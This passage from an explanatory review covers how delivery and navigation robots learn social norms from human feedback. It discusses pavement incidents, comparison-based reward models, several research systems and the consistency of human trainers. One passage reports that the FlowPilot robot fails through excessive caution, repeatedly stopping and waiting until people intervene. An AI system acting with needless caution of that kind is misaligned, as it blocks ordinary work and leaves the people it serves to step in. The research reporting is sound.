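A more specific reason to doubt that the learned tours were more polite is that the robot decided whether visitors heard more about an exhibit, while on the fixed tours visitors decided for themselves. The robot gave extra detail most often near the start, and later only when engagement was medium or high. A considerate human guide might do much the same, but could also ask. Removing the question may by itself have lengthened tours, since a question on a touchscreen gives visitors a convenient moment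 to leave. A reward that took account of norms would have to reflect the value visitors place on being asked, which a camera can't detect very reliably from their faces.

Most of the norms Lindsey followed came from the table of permitted actions, which the researchers wrote by hand. Learning improved the tour within those limits. That seems sensible for a robot among strangers, but it means the study is evidence about holding people's attention in public, and only indirect evidence about learning social norms there.

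### Delivery robots in 2026

Lindsey's reward came from the people taking its tour and not from passers-by, who make up nearly everyone a delivery robot meets. Burk Chun, a co-founder of the operator Serve Robotics, told Fortune (2025) that more people will walk beside one of its robots than will ever receive a delivery from one. She also said that people, unlike robots, have a right to be on pavements, and that walking habits differ between cities, so a robot has to relearn them when it moves to a new one.

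The number of such encounters has grown quickly. Serve Robotics had more than 2,000 robots at the end of 2025, according to its *Form 10-K*, an annual report to American regulators. Its newest model can reach 11 miles per hour (18 km/h). The Avride robots that deliver for Uber Eats in Philadelphia weigh about 150 pounds (68 kg), according to the company.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* (2026) reports that an Avride robot bumped into Li Gordon-Washington from behind at a Philadelphia street corner in April 2026. She kicked it by reflex, and it came at her once or twice more. The encounter left her with a scratch. Avride said that the robot was completing a turn and that the contact was minor.

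That kick was about as clear as a trainer's feedback can be, because it came at once, concerned one obvious action and clearly showed disapproval. Avride's robot carried on, although a button press at the same moment would have been enough feedback for Nexi's program.

Other incidents involve norms that few designers would think to write down. Landymore's *Two Delivery Bots Blunder Into the Middle of a Police Incident* describes two robots that came face to face beside police and firefighters who were helping a man in apparent distress. Neither robot seemed able to proceed, and an onlooker remarked that he would certainly be arrested for standing where one of them was. Communities enforce the norm of staying out of emergency responders' way, but none of the navigation rewards for crowds has a term for it. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025)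 reports that a Serve robot in Los Angeles blocked a fire engine answering a call in September 2025, within days of another Serve robot's collision with a man who has cerebral palsy.

Some incidents that look like bad manners have nothing to do with what a robot has learned about people. In September 2026, a runner filmed a group of Coco delivery robots blocking a pavement in Chicago. CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026) describes residents' frustration at pavement jams. In ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026), Coco blames a deployment error that made several robots change route at once as they left their station, so each robot might have behaved well on its own. Earlier that year, a Coco robot and a Serve robot had also crashed into bus shelters in the city. In GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’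 scientists say* (2026), Vijay Kumar, the dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes such failures to situations that developers have not yet modelled. Clean glass, for example, is harder for a robot to detect than a dirty surface.

### The arrest in Philadelphia

On 14 October 2026, police in Philadelphia arrested Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor, for disorderly conduct after she stood in front of an Uber Eats robot and repeatedly refused to let it pass. *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot* (Sottile, 2026) describes blocking robots as a habit of hers.

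Marvin explained in PhillyVoice's *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months* (2026) that she is protesting against companies that replace human delivery workers to increase their profits. She has no complaint about how the robots drive, so a more courteous robot would not satisfy her.

If the robot had learned from passers-by and treated a person standing in its way as disapproval, it would have looked for a fault in its last few actions, which had none. It might have learned to slow down earlier, keep further from people or avoid that street, and it would have driven less well among pedestrians who didn't object to it. Marvin's objection is stronger evidence of a norm than a customer's frown would be, because she demands that others respect the norm, and some of them no doubt agree with her. But the norm concerns whether the robot should be there at all, and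 changing its movement policy can't settle that.

Milder reactions are no easier to interpret. *Why a pink potato-like robot is wheeling around Philadelphia* (Byrne, 2026) reports that Philip Dames, an engineer at Temple University, saw "the whole spectrum" of reactions within weeks of the launch in March. One person kicked a robot over around midnight, and another sat on one and wrote on it that it should be destroyed. Most people hardly looked. A program that counts silence as approval, as APPLE does, would rate the robots' behavior as almost perfect, and most of its negative feedback would come from a few acts of vandalism.

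### What happens to a complaint

Passers-by can contact the robots' operators. Avride's robots carry a phone number and a QR code. Serve Robotics prints its phone number on its robots in raised lettering and braille. In *Our commitments to accessibility*, the company also gives an email address and promises that staff will track concerns and review what happened, using the robot's logs and video when available. A Serve spokeswoman told Axios that the phone number was there "if ever truly necessary" (*Food delivery robots are chilling on Atlanta sidewalks*, 2025).

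Serve also consults organised groups. People with disabilities helped to develop its accessibility features, and blind people had a say in the sounds the robots make. According to Serve Robotics' *Introducing Our First Responder Interaction Plan (FRIP)*, feedback from local police and fire agencies shapes how the company works with emergency crews. These groups influence the designers through meetings, which ordinary pedestrians don't attend.

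Serve Robotics does not describe using passers-by's judgements to train its models, either in the business section of its annual report or on its accessibility page. In the report, Serve says it improves its AI models with more data, including the unusual situations its robots meet every day. It lists the models' tasks as recognising pavements, crossings, doorways, traffic signals, obstacles and people, and predicting where people and vehicles will move. The list does not include predicting whether people approve of the robot.

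So no such channel is disclosed, though one could exist informally. A complaint might lead an engineer to a recording, and the recording might end up in the training data. But the engineer would then decide what the robot had done wrong, and would therefore be the trainer. Avride and Coco describe a similar process in their public statements. After the collision with Gordon-Washington, Avride said its team had taken measures to make a repeat less likely, and Coco said it had corrected the routing and added safeguards. In both cases people fixed the software after an incident, much as SA-CADRL's designers added a penalty for passing on the wrong side.

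Companies also tend to treat a complaint as a possible claim for damages. Gordon-Washington told Avride that she wasn't seeking compensation, but its representative still offered to file a report with the insurer. 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize* reports that after a Starship robot knocked over a pedestrian at Arizona State University, the company wanted to offer her its insurance details and some promo codes. Insurers need to know who was hurt and how badly, but using a complaint to teach a robot requires knowing what the robot was doing just before the incident.

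Public disapproval has had more effect through politics. A Chicago alderman, Daniel La Spata, refused to let Coco and Serve expand across his ward after overwhelmingly negative feedback from residents, according to a Block Club Chicago report quoted by the newsletter The Bear Cave. The feedback affected where the robots may go, but the companies still decided how the robots behaved on the streets they already used.

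Operators could instead infer approval from faces, as Lindsey does, but this may be legally risky. In October 2026, two class actions accused Coco and Serve of illegally collecting biometric information, according to CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve* (2026). Serve lists Illinois's biometric privacy law among the legal risks to its business. Pedestrians, unlike museum visitors who start a tour, have not chosen to deal with the robot. Feedback that people give on purpose, by scanning a code or pressing a button on the robot, would avoid most of this problem. Researchers have tried related ideas in simulation and offline, by planning from complaints and by training pavement navigation on preference comparisons.

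### Complaints without a denominator

Field reports describe situations that nobody would stage in a laboratory. An ethics committee would not let a 68-kilogram robot run into a volunteer from behind at a crossing, and experimenters do not recruit people who think the robot should not exist. Designers can also learn from a single report about a norm they had missed, such as keeping clear of an emergency.

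Complaints and incident reports are a poor guide to how often things go wrong. Gordon-Washington needed about ten phone calls and half a day to make her complaint, and Pennsylvania's transport department told The Philadelphia Inquirer that hers was the first incident of its kind officially reported in the state. Operators there must report incidents within 24 hours, but Avride publishes no figures on complaints. In Chicago, a petition against pavement robots has gathered more than 4,300 signatures and over 1,000 descriptions of incidents, but the people who filled it in are not a random sample of pedestrians.

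The total number of reported incidents is a poor guide to how often robots upset people. Suppose a city has 100 robots and each passes 200 people a day, though both figures are guesses. That makes 7.3 million encounters a year, so 1,000 reported incidents would be one in every 7,300 encounters. If only one annoyed person in a hundred complains, the true rate is one in 73, and each robot upsets somebody two or three times a day rather than about once every five weeks.

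Unlike the pavement reports, the museum study includes a record of every tour, even those where nothing happened, and a period in which the researchers switched the new behaviour off. Delivery companies could copy this design by giving half their robots a wider passing distance, swapping the two groups' settings after a month and comparing complaints per kilometre. Protests against the robots' presence would affect both groups about equally, so a lasting difference in complaints between the two settings would suggest that the passing distance caused it.

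## Simulation and offline studies: rewards learned from comparisons, ratings and complaints

Operators of delivery robots hear from only a few of the people their robots annoy. In simulation, a robot can cross a crowd thousands of times without bothering anyone, and people can judge the recordings at a desk. Researchers have trained robots on such comparisons, ratings and complaints. In some of these studies, the judgements came from a written rule, a simulated pedestrian or an AI model instead of a person.

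### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

A trainer who picks the better of two clips gives the program no numbers, so the program has to find rewards that would explain the choice. It uses a neural network that assigns a reward to every step of a clip, and it adds these up to get a total for each clip. If the totals are *R*₁ and *R*₂, the predicted probability that the trainer prefers the first clip is

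*P* = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)).

With totals of 2 and 1, the probability that the trainer picks the clip with the higher total is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Equal totals give 50%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. This is the Bradley–Terry model. Under it, trainers sometimes pick the worse clip, mostly when the two clips are about equally good.

The program then adjusts the network to make the trainers' choices more probable. The error on each comparison is −ln *p*, where *p* is the predicted probability of the trainer's choice. In the example, the error is 0.31 if she picks the first clip and 1.31 if she picks the second, which changes the network more.

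The prediction depends only on the difference between the totals, so totals of 102 and 101 also give 73%. A comparison therefore shows which clip is better but not whether either is acceptable. If the robot is rude in both, the trainer can only pick the less rude one. For clips of equal length, adding the same bonus to every step changes none of the predictions, but it could change what the robot does. The robot can collect more bonuses by taking longer, much as Lindsey's positive rewards favoured long museum tours.

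Credit assignment is also a problem, because the trainer judges the whole clip. If the robot crosses a room well and then cuts somebody off, the trainer's rejection lowers the reward for the good steps too. That reward recovers only when similar steps appear in clips that trainers prefer, which is one reason the method needs so many comparisons.

### FAPL: 1,500 comparisons of simulated crossings

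Wang and colleagues, whose volunteers disliked the SARL robot's sudden stops, had built a robot called FAPL (2022) that learned from comparisons instead of the hand-written CADRL reward. (Their paper prints the formula with a different denominator, which would turn the 73% into 37%. This is presumably a misprint.)

Raters have little to choose between when a robot moves at random, so Wang and colleagues first recorded more useful behaviour. They drove the simulated robot to its goal 500 times by keyboard and let it practise for 3,000 runs with a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The program cut the recordings into clips of about 15 seconds. Raters judged the researchers' driving along with the other clips, so they could prefer another clip to a clumsy demonstration.

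Ten raters, all students or professionals in robotics, compared 1,500 pairs of clips, choosing one clip or calling a tie. At half a minute per pair, this is about 12.5 hours of viewing, or 75 minutes each if the raters shared the work equally. The program selected the pairs whose outcome was hardest to predict, since those answers would be the most informative. Each time the reward model changed, the program recalculated the rewards for all stored steps before the robot trained on them.

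Wang and colleagues tested the trained robot in 500 new simulated scenes for each crowd size. "Discomfort" in the table is the share of time the robot spent too close to somebody. APL is a version of FAPL without the demonstrations or the practice runs, trained on its own set of 1,500 comparisons.

| Robot | Discomfort, 5 people | Discomfort, 10 people | Discomfort, 15 people | Seconds to goal, 10 people |
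|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADRL | 0.203 | 0.258 | 0.435 | 34.7 |
| SARL | 0.137 | 0.172 | 0.251 | 32.5 |
| RGL | 0.288 | 0.354 | 0.474 | 27.4 |
| APL | 0.029 | 0.043 | 0.061 | 28.7 |
| FAPL | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.048 | 30.1 |

With ten simulated people, FAPL scored 0.025 for discomfort, compared with 0.172 for SARL, and arrived about two seconds sooner. APL did nearly as well as FAPL, so the comparisons seem to matter much more than the demonstrations and practice.

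I'd expect part of the gap to come from the way the test measured discomfort.

 

The test counted any gap below 0.3 m as uncomfortable, but the reward used to train CADRL, SARL and RGL penalises only gaps below 0.2 m. A robot that passed everyone at 0.25 m would therefore receive no penalty in training, but every pass would count as uncomfortable in the test. Wang and colleagues did not retrain the older systems with a 0.3 m threshold, so it is unclear how much of the sevenfold difference comes from human feedback. Still, FAPL's reward had no distance threshold, and its robot learned from the raters' choices to stay mostly outside 0.3 m.

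The simulator also limited what the raters could teach. The simulated people ignored the robot, so no clip showed anyone flinching or stepping aside. They never stopped to talk either, so raters couldn't object to a robot interrupting a conversation. A reward model can't learn a norm that never comes up in the clips, even though it doesn't need a separate term for each norm as a formula does.

### Ten volunteers and a physical robot

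Wang and colleagues then put SARL, APL and FAPL on a physical robot in an open space of about 23 by 16 metres. Ten volunteers with an average age of 22 walked through the space in two groups. Each group tested all three programs in three scenarios, for a total of 18 tests, and nobody knew which program was controlling the robot. After each test the volunteers rated the robot for comfort and naturalness from 1 to 5.

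Volunteers who had spent more than two seconds within 0.6 m of the robot rated FAPL clearly higher on both comfort and naturalness. One liked that the robot "turned right to give me enough space" before they met. Volunteers who had stayed further away gave all three programs middling scores for comfort, and Wang and colleagues think this group lacked the direct experience to judge. The two groups agreed more closely on naturalness, because the noise of a sudden stop could be heard across the room.

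These ratings are better evidence than the simulation because they came from the people the robot passed. But there were only ten raters, and the safety rule that stopped the robot at sharp turns may have lowered SARL's scores. *NaviSTAR* (2023), from the same group, increased the number of comparisons to 5,000, made by more than ten people, and tested its robot with eight volunteers.

### Ratings of whole runs

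Ratings can show that two clips are both rude, which a comparison can't. In *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings of 4,402 robot trajectories and trained a program to predict them. They intend the predicted score to be used to compare and train robots. It could supply the standard social measure that Kabir and Mysorewala found missing from the field.

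About 96% of the trajectories in the collection came from a simulator, so the score mostly reflects how people rate simulated robots. People also find it harder to rate one thing than to say which of two is better, which is why Wang and colleagues chose comparisons.

### Planning from complaints alone

Complaints require even less of people. The planner in *Socially-Aware Robot Planning via Bandit Human Feedback* (Luo, Zhang and Zavlanos, 2020) receives only whether each person complains about a path, and it counts silence as approval. A complaint doesn't indicate where the person is, which part of the path is at fault or what is wrong with it.

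The planner tries to bring the number of complaints down to zero. It makes a random change to the path, then the opposite change, and asks for complaints about both versions. From these it estimates the direction in which complaints increase:

*g* = *n* [*h*(*x* + δ*u*) − *h*(*x* − δ*u*)] / 2δ × *u*

Here *x* is the list of points along the path, *n* is the number of coordinates in that list, *u* is the random direction of change, δ is its size and *h* is the number of complaints. The planner then moves the path slightly in the direction opposite to *g*. If bending the path towards the window draws five complaints and bending it away draws two, the planner bends it away. If both versions draw four complaints, it learns nothing from that round, even if four different people complained each time.

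In Luo and colleagues' method, a conventional motion planner adjusts each path before anyone judges it, which guarantees that the robot can drive it without hitting a fixed object. The method relies on complaints to teach the robot not to hit people, although a hard limit would be better for this.

The planner is not guaranteed to find a path without complaints. In the simulations, up to 60 people stood in a square 20 units wide, each with a private circle of 0.3 to 0.7 units, and complained if the path crossed it. With 60 people, the planner failed to eliminate complaints within 50 rounds in 5 of 20 trials. When people also reported which part of the path bothered them, it failed in only one. That extra detail cut the average number of rounds from about 18 to 9 and made the paths shorter.

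Luo and colleagues call this a low burden because each round involves only two requests for feedback. But each round covers three paths (two trial versions and the revised one), so a diner would have to judge about 55 paths over 18 rounds. She would probably stop answering well before that, and the planner would count her silence as approval.

The simulated people were also unusually easy to satisfy, because they complained for only one reason and never by mistake. The method cannot easily handle complaints that the robot is too far away, which a robot waiter would get. It also doesn't build a reward model, so what it learns in one room is of little use in another. Its advantage is that it can adapt when people's tolerance changes. When 50 simulated people kept moving, three rounds after each move were enough to reduce complaints considerably. Nobody tested the planner on a physical robot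 or with real people.

### HALO: yes-or-no questions about camera images

The raters and simulated people in these studies judged paths on a flat plan. *HALO* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that learns from the view through a robot's camera. Most of its data comes from SCAND, a set of recordings of people driving robots around the University of Texas campus in Austin. The team annotated about 107,000 frames from SCAND. They added about 33,000 of their own, including frames from roughly 100 short runs that were heading for a collision, because the SCAND drivers almost never made mistakes.

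For each frame, annotators answered five questions: whether the robot could turn left, turn right, slow down or speed up, and whether it was in danger or behaving badly. They could carry their answers forward until something in the scene changed.

The program turns these answers into a ranking of 25 possible actions, each combining one of five speeds with one of five rates of turn. The human driver's action normally comes first, and the others rank lower the more they differ from it. The answers determine how steeply the scores fall in each direction. If an annotator flags danger, a slower action with a sharp turn replaces the driver's at the top.

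HALO fits its reward model to the whole ranking with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the comparison formula. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best action from the full list, then the best of those left, and so on. For three actions with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of that order is

7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1) × 2.72 / (2.72 + 1) = 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.49.

In HALO, one ranking of 25 actions replaces 300 separate comparisons, but no annotator ranked all 25 actions. The order comes mostly from what the driver did, so HALO relies at least as much on demonstration as on evaluative feedback.

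The team tested HALO on a Husky, a four-wheeled robot, in three places with pedestrians. The table shows how often it reached its goal without a collision in ten attempts. The first two rows use the same offline reinforcement learning method, which learns from stored recordings without letting the robot experiment.

| How the robot chose its actions | Outdoor crosswalk | Outdoors in low light | Hallway with glass walls |
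|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on the HALO reward | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Policy trained on a hand-written reward | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Conventional planner with a laser scanner | 80% | 100% | 0% |

HALO did much better than the hand-written reward, but the conventional planner matched or beat HALO outdoors. The planner failed in the hallway because its laser couldn't detect glass, which has little to do with social norms. The other main measure was how closely the robot followed a human driver's path. Nobody asked the pedestrians what they thought. In low light, the HALO-trained policy often passed closer to them than a version that combined the HALO reward with a planner.

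Seneviratne and colleagues also report that the robot sometimes avoided an obstacle, then turned back into it once the obstacle was out of the camera's view. The annotators saw the same narrow view, so they could not penalize the robot for crowding someone just outside the frame.

### SPLC: comparisons without people

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) use no human judges in *SPLC*. (This is a different Chen from the two behind CADRL and SARL.) They argue that people's labels are expensive and subjective, so they generate 2,000 comparisons from three written criteria. A clip without a collision beats a clip with one. If the clips tie on collisions, the one in which the robot gets further towards its goal wins. Time spent dangerously close to people only adjusts the strength of the preference based on progress.

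The size of that adjustment matters. Normally the program records the clip with more progress as preferred with a strength of 0.7, where 0.5 would be a tie. The correction for closeness is

α = 0.1 × tanh(difference in risk),

with the difference scaled to lie between −1 and 1, so α never exceeds 0.076. Suppose one robot spends the whole clip crowding people, while another keeps its distance but ends up a few centimetres further from its goal. The first robot still wins, with a strength of at least 0.62. SPLC therefore replaces the hand-written reward with a hand-written judge, and this judge always puts progress ahead of courtesy.

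Chen and colleagues compared the resulting reward with a hand-written one and one learned from human comparisons. They used three offline learning algorithms and 500 simulated crossings among six people. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal.

| Source of the reward | IQL | CQL | TD3BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written formula | 93.4% | 36.4% | 82.4% |
| Human comparisons | 93.2% | 82.6% | 62.2% |
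| SPLC's criteria | 94.6% | 95.4% | 90.6% |

With the first algorithm, SPLC's lead over human comparisons is seven crossings out of 500, which could easily be chance, but with the other two it is large. Chen and colleagues attribute the lead to bias in the human labels. However, the test measured only success, collisions, timeouts and speed, which overlap with SPLC's first two criteria, collisions and progress. Human raters may have cared about something the test didn't measure, such as how much room the robot left.

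The consistency of the labels may well have helped the robot learn to navigate too, since contradictory answers make a reward model harder to fit, but consistent labels can still be wrong about manners. In the physical test, a short demonstration, a small TurtleBot4 reached its target among five pedestrians without hitting any of them, but nobody collected the pedestrians' opinions.

### FlowPilot: learning from operators' takeovers

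*From Imitation to Alignment* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowPilot, which steers a robot along pavements using one camera and a GPS receiver. FlowPilot is the closest of these systems to the delivery robots in Philadelphia and Chicago. Before the preference training, its policy learned by imitation, first from public recordings and then from 300 hours in which people remotely drove a fleet of 281 robots.

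A human operator watched the robot's planned path on a laptop and took over with a joystick whenever the plan looked unsafe or socially inappropriate. Each takeover became a preference comparison that ranked the operator's path above the robot's plan, so it served as both a correction and a judgement.

FlowPilot uses these comparisons without a reward model. It applies essentially the same formula, but with the logarithms of two probabilities in place of the totals. Suppose the policy gives the operator's path a probability of 10% and its own plan 40%. In the simplest version, the formula gives the operator's path a 20% chance of being preferred (10 out of 50). Since the operator preferred that path, training raises its probability relative to that of the policy's plan. The actual system does this with 64 typical paths and then refines the chosen one.

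A few corrections can easily spoil a policy that took 300 hours of driving to learn, so the program also penalises changes that move it far from the original. In simulation, where a planner stood in for the operator, the original policy completed 42% of short test routes. Preference training without the penalty reduced this to 29%. With the penalty, the robot completed 55% of routes and collided in 31% of runs, down from 43%, but it left the pavement in 14% of runs, up from 1%.

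The main physical test covered 16 routes in eight settings, about 2.8 km in all. With preference training, operators had to drive 1.2% of the distance, down from 2.0%, and they took over 52.1% less often per unit of distance. The robot behaved in a socially compliant way over 92.8% of the distance, up from 90.4%. Tests over a further 17.8 km at dusk and at night also showed improvements.

These are useful gains on real pavements, but both the training data and the main test results came from operators' judgements. The paper doesn't describe hiding from operators which version was driving, and an operator who expected the trained version to do better might have waited longer before stepping in. Passers-by gave no feedback, so if a robot annoyed someone in a way that looked fine on the operator's screen, the program would have recorded nothing.

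Most of the remaining failures came from excessive caution. In a narrow space between pedestrians and other robots, FlowPilot kept stopping until somebody intervened. At a crossing, it waited as long as a pedestrian stayed nearby. Both behaviors would look safe in the records, but Chicago residents complained about robots standing still in narrow passages.

| Method | Who judged | What they judged | Physical robot among people |
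|---|---|---|---|
| FAPL | Ten students and professionals in robotics | Pairs of simulated clips | Yes, and ten volunteers rated it |
| Planning from complaints | Simulated people | Planned paths | No |
| HALO | The team's annotators | Images from the robot's camera | Yes, but nobody asked the pedestrians |
| SPLC | Three written criteria | Simulated clips | Briefly, but nobody asked the pedestrians |
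| FlowPilot | Human operators, or a planner in simulation | The robot's camera view and planned path | Yes, but nobody asked the passers-by |

### AI models as judges

Vision-language models, which take in images and text, offer another way to avoid paying raters. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) traces the idea to RL-VLM-F. That method gave such a model a written description of the task and single images of a robot's work, asked which image was better, and fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to the answers. The rest of the training stays the same, so the result depends on how well the vision-language model's choices match people's.

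In *SocialNav-SUB*, Munje, Tang and colleagues (2025) used 60 crowded scenes from SCAND, each two and a half seconds long. They put 4,968 multiple-choice questions to AI models and to at least five people per scene. The questions covered positions, movement, and whether and how the robot and the pedestrians were interacting.

The simpler of their two scores is the share of respondents who gave the same answer as the model. If four of five people think a pedestrian is giving way to the robot, a model that gives the majority answer scores 0.8 and one that gives the minority answer scores 0.2. The second score divides this share by the share who gave the most common answer, so the two models get 1 and 0.25. If people split three to two, a model that gives the minority answer gets 0.67, a smaller penalty because the question was evidently hard.

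The best model agreed with people fairly often, but less often than the most common human answer or a simple program with fixed rules did. The models tested included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, which newer models have since overtaken. *Social Signal Bench* (2026) tested more recent models in November 2026 on signals such as confusion, stress and disagreement in video. The best, Muse Spark 1.3, scored 40.9, where 100 is perfect. People find these signals hard too. Four human raters who heard only the clips' audio scored 40.6, and an individual rater can score below a leading model. An AI judge may therefore be about as good as one person at reading these signals, but its judgement is still a poor basis for deciding whether a diner minded where the robot stopped.

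Choosing a path seems easier. In *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026), 54 people looked at images with three or four possible paths drawn on them and picked the one they would take. A vision-language model answered the same question 12 times per image. Its two most common choices matched the main human choices in most images. That result is weaker than it sounds, because two paths picked at random from three or four would include the most popular one between half and two thirds of the time.

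AI models also do better with distance than with subtler cues. In *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), a model handled 14 of 17 situations correctly when a person's distance triggered the request. When gaze triggered it, the model described the behaviour correctly in only 65 of 108 clips, though the actions it chose were usually reasonable. A single expert, who had also helped label the original data, judged which answers were correct.

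*TrustRoboReward* (2026) reports that an AI judge that both scores and compares clips often contradicts itself, and that its comparisons agree with people better than its scores do. Designers who use an AI judge should therefore probably ask it for comparisons, although these won't show whether the better of two clips is good enough.

### What raters miss when they watch a recording

In the path and scene studies, both the people and the AI models were given images. Even perfect agreement between them would show only that a model's output matches an onlooker's judgment, which may differ from that of the person the robot passes.

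In *Point of View*, Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured this difference. They placed 24 people in a virtual reality scene in which two groups of three pedestrians walked towards each other while a robot passed through. Participants saw the same robot paths from above, from the viewpoint of the nearest pedestrian (whom the robot passed at 0.95 m), and from the viewpoint of a pedestrian 2.53 m away. They rated how sociable and how disturbing the robot seemed.

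Raters found the robot significantly more disturbing from the nearest pedestrian's position than from above, by about 0.45 standard deviations. Ratings from above and from 2.53 m were almost the same, so an overhead recording seems to give raters roughly the experience of a bystander. Sociability ratings did not differ significantly between the overhead view and the nearest pedestrian's, so raters watching an overhead recording may judge sociability reasonably well but underestimate how unsettling a close pass is.

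The effect may be larger with a physical robot, which makes noise and could hit someone. Agrawal and colleagues left out both factors to isolate the effect of the viewpoint. They also had the robot nod at the participant, which made it seem more sociable but didn't significantly reduce the disturbance. The robot slowed to 60% of its usual speed while nodding, so the slower approach may partly explain why it seemed more sociable.

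Much of the recent rating data comes from people who watched robots from an overhead view. *Metrics vs Surveys* (2025) recorded physical robots among people in a laboratory, then converted the recordings into overhead animations for survey respondents to rate. In *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (2026), online participants watched overhead videos of a person following a robot and guessed how competent the robot had seemed to that person.

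In-person studies do not always reveal more than offline ones. *Look Further* (2026) tested a delivery robot with 42 people in person. When the robot approached from the front, participants rated it as safer and smoother than the alternatives if it could detect them from further away. In a residential setting with limited visibility, the same ability brought no improvement, and many participants said afterwards that they had barely noticed any difference between the robot's behaviours. A rater who can replay two clips side by side might well notice differences that people meeting the robot in person would miss.

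Recordings are therefore likely to make small differences in movement look important and close passes look harmless. Adding more raters would not correct this, because they would all be watching from the same place. Researchers could easily check for these errors by asking the FAPL volunteers who came within 0.6 m of the robot to compare the same behaviours that the raters compared on screen.

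## Experiments on trainers: how consistent human feedback is

A customer presses "good" on Monday when a robot waiter stops 70 cm from her chair, and "bad" on Friday when it does the same thing. She may expect more of the robot by Friday. Or she may have meant Monday's press as encouragement, and the program recorded it as approval of the distance. If the robot reads her face instead of a button, she may have frowned on Friday because of the soup. If the two ratings came from different customers, those customers may prefer different distances.

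Feedback can therefore be inconsistent in four ways: one person's feedback can change over time, people can mean something different from what the algorithm assumes, what they show can differ from what they mean, and different people can give different feedback. All four appear in the data as different scores for similar behaviour, but they need different remedies.

### Trainers change over time

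*Pref-GUIDE* is based on the idea that trainers' standards drift. The evidence comes from 50 people, who each watched a program learn three games and scored it continuously for five or ten minutes per game. In one person's ratings, the method's designers found pairs of near-identical moments, at least 100 steps apart, with very different scores. For most of the others too, the similarity of two moments poorly predicted the similarity of their scores. The designers think people praise a beginner program for exploring and later expect it to head for the goal.

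Some of these differences may be reasonable. Searching a corner makes sense once, but repeating the search wastes time, even though both searches look the same in three frames of video. Similarly, a diner may welcome a robot's first visit to her table and resent a second one a minute later.

The order in which people meet robots may also affect how they rate them. Participants in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) gave the first robot they saw an average rating of 3.86 and the second 3.35. Those who met a robot with a broken gripper liked it less overall, but their balance of positive and negative feedback followed a similar pattern to everyone else's, so people's feedback on a robot's actions does not always reflect their general opinion of it.

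People also change how much feedback they give. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) note in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that trainers in several earlier studies gave less feedback over time, perhaps because they were satisfied or tired. Sophie's Kitchen, the cake-baking game, was an exception. Its trainers told Thomaz and colleagues in interviews that they gave more rewards once they realised their feedback was helping.

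### Rewards as hints and encouragement

In Sophie's Kitchen, trainers also used rewards in ways the learning algorithm was not designed for. Thomaz and colleagues told trainers that their rewards were feedback messages. Trainers could attach a reward to an object by clicking on it, but the algorithm ignored which object they chose. For 8 of the 18 trainers, fewer than half of these object rewards were about the object the robot had just used. Many said they were trying to show the robot what to use next.

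Q-learning can't use such a hint and may learn the wrong thing from it. Suppose the robot turns to the shelf and the trainer then gives the empty bowl +1 to mean "pick that up". Q-learning credits the reward to the turn. With the game's learning rate of 0.3 and all estimates at zero, the value of turning to the shelf rises to 0.3 and the value of picking up the bowl doesn't change, so the robot learns to favor the turn.

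Many trainers noticed that object rewards had no special effect and stopped giving them. Thomaz and Breazeal then changed the robot so that it could take guidance as well as feedback, and in a second study it learned significantly better on several measures.

Spoken feedback has a similar timing problem. In *How people talk when teaching a robot*, Kim, Leyzberg and colleagues describe people talking to a robotic dinosaur as it chose which toy buildings to knock down. The speakers did not wait for it to finish an action before commenting. A program like Nexi's, which matches feedback only to events at least 0.2 seconds old, could match such a comment to the robot's previous action.

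Thomaz and colleagues suggest two reasons why trainers in Sophie's Kitchen praised more than they punished. The trainers may have wanted to encourage the robot, or may have given up on punishment because the robot showed no immediate reaction to it. If the second is right, a robot that visibly undid its last action after a punishment would get more balanced feedback.

### Feedback that depends on the learner's progress

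TAMER assumes that a trainer will judge the same action in the same situation the same way, whatever the robot has done before. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After each step the dog took, the trainers moved a slider between −50, labelled with punishments such as a mild electric shock, and +50, labelled with praise and treats.

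The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. For two rounds, one group saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green squares, another saw an "alright" dog that took a detour to avoid them, and a third saw a good dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the last round every dog took the detour, so all three groups judged the same first step.

| The dog's earlier behaviour | Average score for the same step |
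|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People who had seen the bad dog, for whom the step was an improvement, scored it significantly higher than either other group did. Similarly, a restaurant robot that moves back from 20 cm to 50 cm away from diners might earn praise in its first week and complaints in its second, even if people still want it to stop at the same distance.

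### The COACH update rule

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm, COACH, on the idea that people's feedback resembles the *advantage* of an action:

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*).

*Q* is the total reward the robot can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then carries on as usual, and *V* is the total it can expect if it behaves as usual from *s* onward. The advantage is therefore how much better the action is than the robot's normal behaviour.

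Suppose that stopping 20, 50 or 80 cm from a diner is worth 0, 6 or 10 points, and that the robot nearly always stops at its usual distance.

| Stopping distance | Advantage while the robot usually stops at 20 cm | Advantage once it usually stops at 80 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 0 | −10 |
| 50 cm | +6 | −4 |
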